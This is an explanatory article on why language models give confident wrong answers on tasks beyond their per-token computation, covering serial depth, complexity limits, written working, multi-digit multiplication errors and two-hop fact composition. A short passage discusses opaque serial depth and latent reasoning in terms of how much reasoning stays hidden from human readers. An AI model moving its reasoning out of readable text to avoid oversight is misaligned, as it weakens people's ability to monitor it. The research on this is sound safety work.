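# Confident wrong answers when a problem exceeds a language model's per-token computation

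## What a language model can compute for each token

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in small pieces called tokens and do a limited amount of computation for each one. Some questions need more computation than a model can do before it must start answering. Models usually answer these questions anyway, in the same fluent, definite prose they use for everything else, and are often wrong.

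Arithmetic provides the clearest examples. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, includes a small test on products of a three-digit and a two-digit number. For 299 × 89, the model's reply included the line "So, 299 × 89 = 26911." The correct product is 26,611. Only the hundreds digit is wrong, and nothing in the line suggests that the answer needs checking. When the prompt also described a method (split the numbers into digits, multiply the digits in pairs, and put the results in their places), the same model got 26611. Of the three products in this part of the test, the model got one right without the method and all three with it. This is a very small sample, but larger tests show the same pattern.

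A confident wrong answer is a false answer stated as fact, with no sign that it may be wrong. A limit on computation can explain why the answer is wrong, but not why the model expresses no doubt. When a model multiplies two numbers, writing "I am not sure of this product" takes no more computation per token than writing the digits. Whether the model can tell when to write those words is a separate question from whether it can multiply.

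### From prompt to next token

A token is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Gemma 3, a family of models that Google has published openly, uses a list of 262,144 tokens. The version called Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that are set in training and control its computation. It turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of 5,376 numbers, and passes the vectors through 62 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part adds to the vector at each position a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately.

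After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token on its list. The full run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. Software then samples a token (picks one at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, notes that a forward pass always gives the same probabilities for the same text. Randomness enters only during sampling.

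This design is called the transformer, and essentially all large language models in use today have it. A transformer can give a direct answer, with no written working before it, or it can first write a chain of thought, which is working written in ordinary tokens. Each of these tokens adds a forward pass.

### The size of the budget

For each token, a language model can do only as much computation as one forward pass allows. The total number of operations is the easier part of this limit to estimate. For most of its parameters, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The total is therefore roughly two operations per parameter per token, or about 54 billion per token for Gemma 3 27B. Attention adds more operations as the text gets longer. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so only those count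 toward the estimate.

The number of operations a model performs per token does not depend on how hard the question is. Gemma performs about 54 billion operations whether it is naming the capital of France or producing the first digit of 299 × 89.

Most of the operations a model performs for each token happen in parallel, so a calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result cannot use them all at once. Such a calculation is limited by serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind show how to quantify serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They are interested in it for safety, because a model that cannot do long reasoning inside one pass has to write some of the reasoning down, where people can read it.

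A neural network can be treated as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires. Each operation either combines two numbers (by addition, multiplication or taking the maximum) or applies a well-behaved function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this size limit, a huge table of every possible input and its output would count as a fairly shallow circuit. For a language model, the count restarts at every token because a person can read tokens. The longest stretch of computation between readable points is called the "opaque serial depth".

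Adding n numbers in pairs, with all the pairs in a round added at once, takes about log₂ n rounds, so a sum of 5,376 numbers takes 13. Every layer sums over the D numbers in a vector, and its attention part also sums over the T tokens in the text. The depth of one pass through L layers, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence, is therefore on the order of L(log T + log D).

In Gemma 3 27B, 52 of the 62 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and each contributes 185 steps. The other ten attend to the whole text and contribute 165 + 2 log₂ T steps each, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Looking up the initial vector, a final rescaling and the conversion to token scores add another 52. The total is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, which comes to 11,662 at the model's full length of about 128,000 tokens. The total rises by 20 steps each time the text doubles in length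 and does not depend on how hard the question is.

The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound on the network's depth and doesn't measure how many steps the model can reason through in its head. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got it by writing down one circuit that does what the network does. A shallower circuit may exist, but finding the shallowest is probably intractable. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 14,856 for the same model. Much of the count also comes from normalisation, which rescales vectors to keep their numbers in a standard range. By the formulas in their appendix, it takes up 89 of the 185 steps in a windowed layer. The bound depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a trained Gemma as for one with random, untrained weights, which can't do anything useful.

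Outsiders cannot calculate even this for a model whose maker keeps its design secret. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research has since adapted the definition into a measure that AI companies could report.

### What one pass cannot express

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, offers a different way to state the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, as long as the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision. (The number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, enough to count positions.)

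TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the usual argument for results of this type. They replace each part of each layer with a small block of gates, using majority gates for the averages that attention takes, and then stack the blocks. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is too. The log T in the Google DeepMind count disappears here because a TC0 gate can take any number of inputs at once, while the operations in that count take at most two.

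A single pass therefore cannot solve every size of a problem that lies outside TC0. Theorists think many ordinary-sounding problems lie outside it, such as determining whether a series of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another, finding the state a simple machine ends up in after a long list of instructions, and solving a system of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's parallel design, which lets hardware process all positions of a text at once and so makes training on a massive scale practical. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

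This theorem is far from settling which questions a chatbot will get wrong, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Nobody has proved that the problems just listed lie outside TC0, and it is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorem also covers only inputs that are "large enough", without specifying how large. And it does not apply once the model can read its own earlier output.

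*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that, for two kinds of problem, the size of input a transformer can handle grows exponentially with its number of layers. The first is recognising a "regular" pattern, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check symbol by symbol. The second is deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. With suitable weights, a transformer with 32 layers can solve the first for strings of up to 107 symbols and the second for graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, these figures rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Width is a poor substitute for depth, because at a fixed depth it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

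So for these problems, the architecture is unlikely to prevent a large model from correctly answering the short questions that people type. But the result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

### How written working adds computation

After the software samples a token, it feeds that token back into the model's first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one in a standard transformer. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use all its layers again to build on it. By their count, a hundred tokens of working would raise the maximum serial depth of Gemma 3 27B from about eleven thousand steps to more than a million. But each token is chosen from 262,144 options and carries at most 18 bits, so the model has to break its work into pieces small enough to write.

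Parity, for example, is the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. To answer directly, the model has to take account of every symbol in a single pass. If it writes out its steps, it can record the running parity after each symbol. Each step is then easy, because the new token depends only on the previous token and one symbol of the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that how much the written working adds depends on how its length compares with the length n of the input. With no written steps, the model can solve only problems in TC0. A number of steps proportional to log n adds very little. The 2023 paper left room for a small gain, but a more recent survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta lists a result that keeps ordinary transformers inside TC0 with that many steps. With a number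 of steps proportional to n, the model can recognise every regular pattern. If the steps may grow as any polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. This equivalence assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running so many passes through a large model is probably impractical.

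The extra tokens also have to carry intermediate results. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, trained small transformers on parity with rows of dots in place of the intermediate steps. The dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were many more dots than input symbols. This makes sense because the extra depth comes from feeding results back to the early layers. A dot adds a forward pass, and so more parallel work, but it is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it returns no result to those layers.

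Researchers have also built models that depart from the standard design described above by feeding an internal vector back into the network in place of a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses this approach under the name "latent thought". Each round adds serial depth without producing readable text.

### Why a particular answer fails

A model can get a question wrong because its architecture cannot express the solution. In that case, no setting of the weights would produce the right answer in the passes available, so further training of the same network would not help. The TC0 theorem is about this kind of failure on large enough inputs.

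Training may also fail to find the right weights even when they exist. Parity and multiplication both lie inside TC0, so the theorem doesn't explain why transformers do badly at them without written working. Amiri and colleagues, building on earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, favour an explanation based on sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would each change the answer if flipped. In parity, flipping any symbol changes the answer. A transformer can represent such a sensitive function only with very finely balanced weights, where a small change ruins the result, and the usual training procedure rarely finds such weights when inputs are long. With written working, the weights don't need to be nearly as finely balanced.

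A model may also write out too few intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to compute parity grows at least in proportion to the input's length, and they proved similar bounds for other tasks, including multiplication. The proofs assume that each attention head picks out a single position, which real attention only approximates. Their experiment was consistent with the proofs. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols and kept only every k-th step of the running parity. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less and failed when k was larger.

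These causes are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone, because writing out more steps can fix errors from any of them. A model that fails when it answers immediately but succeeds with a chain of thought may have reached a limit of its architecture, or it may never have learned the shortcut that would let it skip those steps.

Failures on small problems are easier to diagnose. There are only 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, few enough for a large network to store as a table, so the architecture is unlikely to explain the wrong answer 26911. It is also unlikely to explain some failures that *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) documents. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since had successors, got 127 × 82 wrong. It also got the parity of the five-symbol string 11000 wrong, although 32 layers can in principle handle 107 symbols.

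A task is over-budget for a model when the model cannot do it reliably in the forward passes it has before it must state the answer. The word "reliably" is needed because there is no sharp boundary between the problems a model can do and the ones it can't. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* measures how large problems can get before a model makes its first mistake. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, gets 93.2% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but it is error-free only for factors up to 22. The 3-billion-parameter version is more accurate overall than the 1.5-billion-parameter version (79.3% against 75.9%), yet it is error-free only up to 15, compared with 20 for the smaller model.

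The number of tokens allowed can matter more than the choice of model. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for several models of that year, both with little or no reasoning before the answer and with as much as the settings permit. It counts an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits match. On multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 14.2% to 97.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 20.6% to only 42.2%. Even with maximal reasoning, GPT-5 scored only 34.4% when asked for the standard deviation of a set of numbers, up from 3.8%.

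## Multi-digit multiplication answered without working

The wrong answer 26911 for 299 × 89 was off only in its middle digit. Direct answers to multiplication problems tend to get the middle digits wrong, and working through a larger product shows why.

### One product, column by column

Multiplying 4,837 by 6,259 on paper takes 16 one-digit products, one for each pairing of a digit from the first number with a digit from the second. The places of the two digits determine which column their product goes in, so tens times hundreds goes in the thousands column. The table below starts from the right, as a person would, and shows the carry from each column to the next.

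| Column | One-digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×5 + 3×9 | 62 | 6 | 68 | 8 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 3×5 + 8×9 | 101 | 6 | 107 | 7 | 10 |
| Thousands | 7×6 + 3×2 + 8×5 + 4×9 | 124 | 10 | 134 | 4 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 + 8×2 + 4×5 | 54 | 13 | 67 | 7 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×6 + 4×2 | 56 | 6 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
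| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 30 | none |

Reading the written digits from the bottom row upward gives 30,274,783.

The last digit depends on only one product. The thousands digit depends on the four products in its own column and a carry of 10, which comes from the six products in the three columns to its right. Finding that digit exactly therefore requires ten of the 16 products.

The leading digits depend on even more products, but a rough estimate usually gets them right. Rounding the problem to 4,800 × 6,300 gives 30,240,000, which has the correct first three digits. Rounding doesn't help with the last five digits, because even changing 4,837 to 4,838 changes all of them, making the product 30,281,042.

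An estimate based on leading digits can still get the first digit of the product wrong. If two four-digit numbers begin with 48 and 62, their product is between 29.76 and 30.87 million, so its first digit could be 2 or 3.

Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. When a model reaches the thousands digit of a product, the digits it has already written hold none of the carries it needs. It has to work those out inside its forward passes, and it may have fewer passes than digits. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 splits 12345 into the tokens "123" and "45". A model that splits numbers this way would write 30274783 as 302, 747 and 83, so it would have to produce 747, the digits from the three columns with the most digit products to add, in a single pass.

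### Digits a model can guess

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication in the first half of 2023. On products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Qiu and colleagues later found the same decline when they tested GPT-4 on 100 products of each size. GPT-4 got 97% right when both numbers had two digits, 60% with three, 6% with four and none with five. Their prompt asked for the answer but didn't forbid working, so GPT-4 may not have answered directly every time.

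Dziri and colleagues measured the complexity of a product by drawing it as a computation graph, a diagram with a point for each value in the calculation and arrows from each value to the ones computed from it. In 7 × 49, the digits 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. Adding the 6 to 28, the product of 7 and 4, gives 34, and the final point combines 34 and 3 into 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest path. This resembles serial depth, but it counts the steps of the school method, and a network may use a different method. Dividing the number of points by the depth gives the graph's average parallelism, which is roughly how many values the calculation handles side by side. Accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

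The same researchers also worked out which digits a model could get right without doing the whole calculation. Their measure, relative information gain, is the share of the uncertainty about one digit of the product that disappears once certain digits of the inputs are known:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the product, X is the set of known input digits, H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A value of 1 means that the known digits determine Y, and 0 means that they give no information about it.

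For two four-digit numbers, knowing the last digit of each gives a gain of 1.000 for the last digit of the product, but only 0.101 for its second-to-last digit. Knowing the first digit of each gives a gain of 0.793 for the product's first digit and 0.088 for its second. For the product's four middle digits (2, 7, 4 and 7 in the worked example), no single input digit or pair of input digits gives a gain above 0.01.

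OpenAI's models of the time made the mistakes one would expect from these figures. Even when a product was wrong, they often got its first and last digits, rough size and any trailing zeros right.

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy digit by digit in a much simpler setting. They trained a single-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers, with each product padded to ten digits. The second row of the table shows how many one-digit products fall in each digit's own column.

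| Digit of the product, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products in its column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy (%, rounded) | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score 10%, so the model did little better than guessing on the six middle digits. It got no product entirely right. The network was tiny and trained only briefly, so its overall failure is little evidence about large models. The shape of the curve is more informative because it matches the pattern expected from the columns and the information gains.

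A variation on this experiment suggests that overlap between rows causes the errors. The model got 85.3% of products right when every digit of the second number except the last was zero. When only the first and last digits of the second number were non-zero, as in 60,009, the two rows of the calculation overlapped in just two columns. Accuracy was 40.2% and 28.6% for the digits in those columns and above 85% for all the others.

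Carries caused trouble even with a one-digit multiplier. In 47,134 × 9, the carry from the ones column raises the tens column from 27 to 30, so the next carry is 3 instead of 2. According to the researchers' analysis, each digit of the answer depended on three neighbouring digits of the input, which is too few to follow a carry through several columns.

### Why a wrong product looks right

A wrong product from a language model therefore tends to have the right length, the right first digits and the right last digit. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from larger models in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, the published version of the study that compared GPT-5 with and without long reasoning. They counted exact answers and also scored each answer by roughly the share of its 15 leading digits that were right before the first error.

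On multiplication with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 30.9% on this score, and 14.2% of its answers were exact. Exact answers score 100%, so the wrong ones averaged about 19%, which is roughly three correct leading digits. The same calculation gives three or four correct leading digits for the other models that answered with little or no reasoning.

People often check a product by rounding the numbers or by looking at the last digit. Those checks test the digits that a model is most likely to get right. The wrong answer 30,218,783 for 4,837 × 6,259 would pass both, although comparing remainders after division by 9 would catch it. Someone who guessed the middle digits on paper would leave gaps in the working, but a model's direct answer has no working to inspect, and the text does not show the probability the model assigned to each digit.

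### Capacity or training

Dziri and colleagues suspected that transformers get products right by matching patterns from their training data, without learning the general method. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and their answers. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Extending the training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, made no difference.

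When the model wrote out its steps for products of a size it had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had memorised the answers.

The way models split numbers into tokens is another possible cause. To test this, the team trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million products with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit numbers.

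These results leave open whether the networks lacked the capacity to multiply or only failed to learn how. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by training the same small network in different ways. The network had two layers, each with four attention heads (units that each read from selected earlier positions). It learned from 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the digits of every number reversed so that the ones digit came first.

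With ordinary training on questions and answers alone, the network got about 1% of products right. It got about 81% of individual digits right, or six to seven of the eight digits in a typical answer. More training didn't help, and a network with 12 layers did no better.

In the second method, called implicit chain of thought, the training examples at first included written working. For 12 × 34, the text between the question and the answer was "48 + 360 (408)", with the running sum in brackets. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only questions and answers remained. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without written working.

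To find out how the two trained networks differed, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured how much each output digit responded. In the successful network, the middle output digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on. In the failed one, some of these responses were missing. The researchers could also read each column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from the successful network's internal activations than from the failed one's. (In the worked example, these totals are 63, 68, 107, 134 and so on.)

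In the first of the successful network's two layers, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at some position in the text. Heads in the second layer retrieve the products they need from those positions. For the hundreds digit of 4,837 × 6,259, such a network would collect 7×2, 3×5 and 8×9, plus the products that determine the carry. The successful network also represents the ten digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failed network has no visible arrangement of this kind.

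With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four middle digits. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had reached a local optimum, a state in which no small change to the weights reduces the error, although a very different set of weights would do much better.

They tested this explanation by also training the network to predict the column totals. With this addition, the same two-layer network reached 99% without ever being given written working.

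Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly, at least when the answer starts with the units. Large language models have dozens of layers, so when one gets a four-digit product wrong, the more likely explanation is that its training never led it to a suitable method. This is an inference from a tiny network trained on a single task, and chatbots split numbers differently and write digits in a different order. Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, so ordinary training doesn't always fail as badly as it did in their experiment.

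Depth still matters when a network has very few layers. Qiu and colleagues got five-digit multiplication to work by reversing the digits of the answer, adding layers, and training on more easy problems, in which the second number had only one non-zero digit. With the reversed answers and extra easy problems, accuracy was 0% with one layer, 33.6% with two, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with twelve. But without those two changes, the deeper network scored only 1.6%.

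Kreitner and colleagues represented each number as a single token built from the 64-bit binary format that computers use for decimals. A language model with only six layers then learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

### How many written steps a long product needs

The results on small networks apply to numbers of four or five digits. For longer numbers, Amiri and colleagues proved the same kind of lower bound as for parity. To give the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, a transformer must write a number of steps at least proportional to N.

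As with parity, the proof assumes hard attention (one position per head). Fixing some of the input digits can then limit where the heads can attend, so that each value inside the network depends on only a few of the digits still free. If the working is too short, fixing a few more digits determines everything the network writes, including its answer, while leaving many input digits free. The middle digit of the true product still depends on those free digits, so the network must get some cases wrong.

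The school method for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes a number of steps proportional to N², because it multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Amiri and colleagues constructed a shorter form of working, based on the Fourier transform, that takes a number of steps proportional to N log N. Doubling the length of the numbers roughly quadruples the working in the school method but only slightly more than doubles it in the shorter one. The researchers trained small transformers on binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The models succeeded at every length with the shorter working, but without it they did not learn to multiply in general, and the middle digits caused most of the difficulty.

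The lower bound is consistent with the two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers directly, because the bound describes how the working must grow as numbers get longer and sets no minimum for any fixed length. It also covers only the hardest inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow much shorter working that a network could still learn.

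### Direct answers in 2026

Current models are far better at direct multiplication than GPT-4 was. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt began with ten solved examples, and the models had to answer at once, with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Four-digit products right (%) |
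|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking, because they used the models through outside providers and could not control how each provider ran them. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 99.3% through a provider but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

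Even so, differences in setup alone can't explain such a wide spread. GPT-5.2 got a third of the products right, and GPT-5.5, from the same company, got nearly all of them. Four-digit multiplication therefore exceeds the per-token computation of some of these models but is close to routine for others, so GPT-4's 6% is not a fixed limit of the transformer.

Dziri and colleagues had offered a mathematical reason to expect failure on large products. Suppose a model treats a product as n separate rows, one for each digit of the second number, and gets each row wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that every row is right is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The recent scores are compatible with this argument, but they show that accuracy depends heavily on ε. With four rows, a 10% error rate per row gives 66% correct products, while a rate of 0.4%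 gives about 98%. The argument doesn't determine how small further training can make ε.

Longer numbers are still hard for models to multiply without working. Kreitner and colleagues tested models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With little or no reasoning, the models got between 13.6% and 23.2% of products exactly right. Many of the test numbers were much shorter than 15 digits, and those probably account for most of the correct answers.

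The gains from long reasoning required many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues report that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation across the harder tasks, which also included division, powers and standard deviations. For multiplication alone, the averages ranged from 1,820 to 13,698 tokens. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 one-digit products, so it isn't surprising that the working runs to thousands of tokens.

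However, more tokens did not always mean better answers. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, used the fewest tokens on average and got 87.2% of products right. GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens and got 97.8% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the most tokens and got 27.8% right.

These scores don't show whether a model would have declined to answer or warned the user if it had been free to do so. Kreitner and colleagues told the models to return only a number in a fixed format, with no explanation. Where the provider allowed it, Baherwani and colleagues began the model's reply with the word "Answer:" so that a number would follow immediately.

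## Combining several facts or functions in one step

Answering "Who is the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" requires two facts, that Mary Shelley wrote the book and that her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft. If f maps a book to its author and g maps a person to their mother, the answer is g(f(*Frankenstein*)), a composition of the two functions. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate answer, here Mary Shelley, the bridge entity. Her name isn't in the question, so a model that answers directly has to retrieve it within a forward pass. It is easier to see where the calculation fails here than in long multiplication, because this question needs only one intermediate result.

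The model must identify Mary Shelley in an early layer and then look up her mother in a later one. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this can put the facts in the wrong order. If the first fact is in layer 20 and the second is only in layer 10, the model identifies Shelley too late to look up her mother. A model that writes "Mary Shelley" before answering avoids the problem because it can look up her mother in a new forward pass.

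### What one attention layer can combine

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose functions with too many possible inputs. The prompt lists both functions in full. For example, it might list everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then end with a question about the profession of John's mother. The layer processes the whole prompt at once, so it has to process the list of professions before it has identified Helen as John's mother.

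The proof counts the bits of information this requires. Suppose Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to describe her whole list. If each of n people can have any of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and describing one takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, so Xavier will get some questions wrong.

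In an attention layer, Faye's message is short. Each head's weighted average is one sum divided by another. Faye's part of the prompt contributes d numbers to the upper sum, where d is the size of the head's output, and one number to the lower sum. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits. The layer therefore cannot answer every question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

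If R is the difference between the two sides, the probability of a wrong answer over all possible functions and questions is at least R / (3n log₂ n).

For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The theorem starts to apply at about 5,300 people. With 8,192 people, the list takes 106,496 bits, so the difference, R, is 40,448 bits and the layer must get at least 12.7% of questions wrong.

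We can learn little about chatbots from this theorem, because they have dozens of layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails with more than one layer, since a second layer can look up Helen's profession once the first has found her name. The theorem also covers functions listed in the prompt, whereas answering a question about *Frankenstein* usually depends on facts stored in the model's weights.

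*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the approach to any fixed number of layers, L. It describes a task with L successive compositions that a small transformer with L + 1 layers can solve, but one with only L layers cannot unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length. Unlike arguments based on TC0, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

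But the proof applies only to extremely long prompts. It requires Hdp to be at most N^(1/16ᴸ), where N is the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers of the size in the example above, N would have to be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,234 digits. The limit may apply to much shorter prompts, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a large model to fail on an ordinary two-hop question.

Models can still fail on tiny examples. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would give the right answer 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The models had probably not learned to chain the two lookups, since lists of only three people are too short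 to be the cause.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both single-hop questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. The researchers called this the compositionality gap. It is usually reported as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every single-hop question correctly.

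Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. Their 18 tasks included naming the capital of a landmark's country and doubling the sum of a number and 100. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. The table shows combined results on four of the tasks for more models.

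| Model | Written reasoning first? | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | No | 72 |
| Llama 3 405B | No | 39 |
| OLMo 2 1B | No | 74 |
| OLMo 2 32B | No | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31 |
| GPT-4o | No | 49 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Writing out up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini much more than DeepSeek-R1.

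The size of the gap also depends on the questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of at most 18% on two-hop questions when the model had answered both parts correctly.

### Right answers without composition

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. When asked who the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was, a model could answer Mary Wollstonecraft without retrieving Mary Shelley, because many texts mention Wollstonecraft and the novel together. It might also guess from part of the question, for instance by naming a famous mother of a writer.

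Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to filter out such shortcuts. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed either the song's title or the words "the performer of" and ran the query again. If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", they dropped the query for that model. This filter excluded about 14% of the queries for Llama 2 7B.

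The filter cannot detect when a model has memorised the answer to the whole question. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions to memorised answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside Llama 3 3B using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But the director's name never appeared when the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, even when it got the year right.

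The model therefore seems to answer some two-hop questions directly. It tended to do so when a single fixed shift could roughly map the input vectors to the answer vectors. Tasks on which the bridge entity showed up more clearly had only slightly higher accuracy (r² = 0.22). The logit lens can miss information stored in other forms, but a second decoding method gave similar results.

### Where the second lookup fails

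To find out when a model retrieves the bridge entity, Biran and colleagues copied a vector from one run of the model into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the vector represented. In the query about "Imagine", they looked for Lennon at the song's title and for Ono at the last word. They compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong despite answering both single hops correctly.

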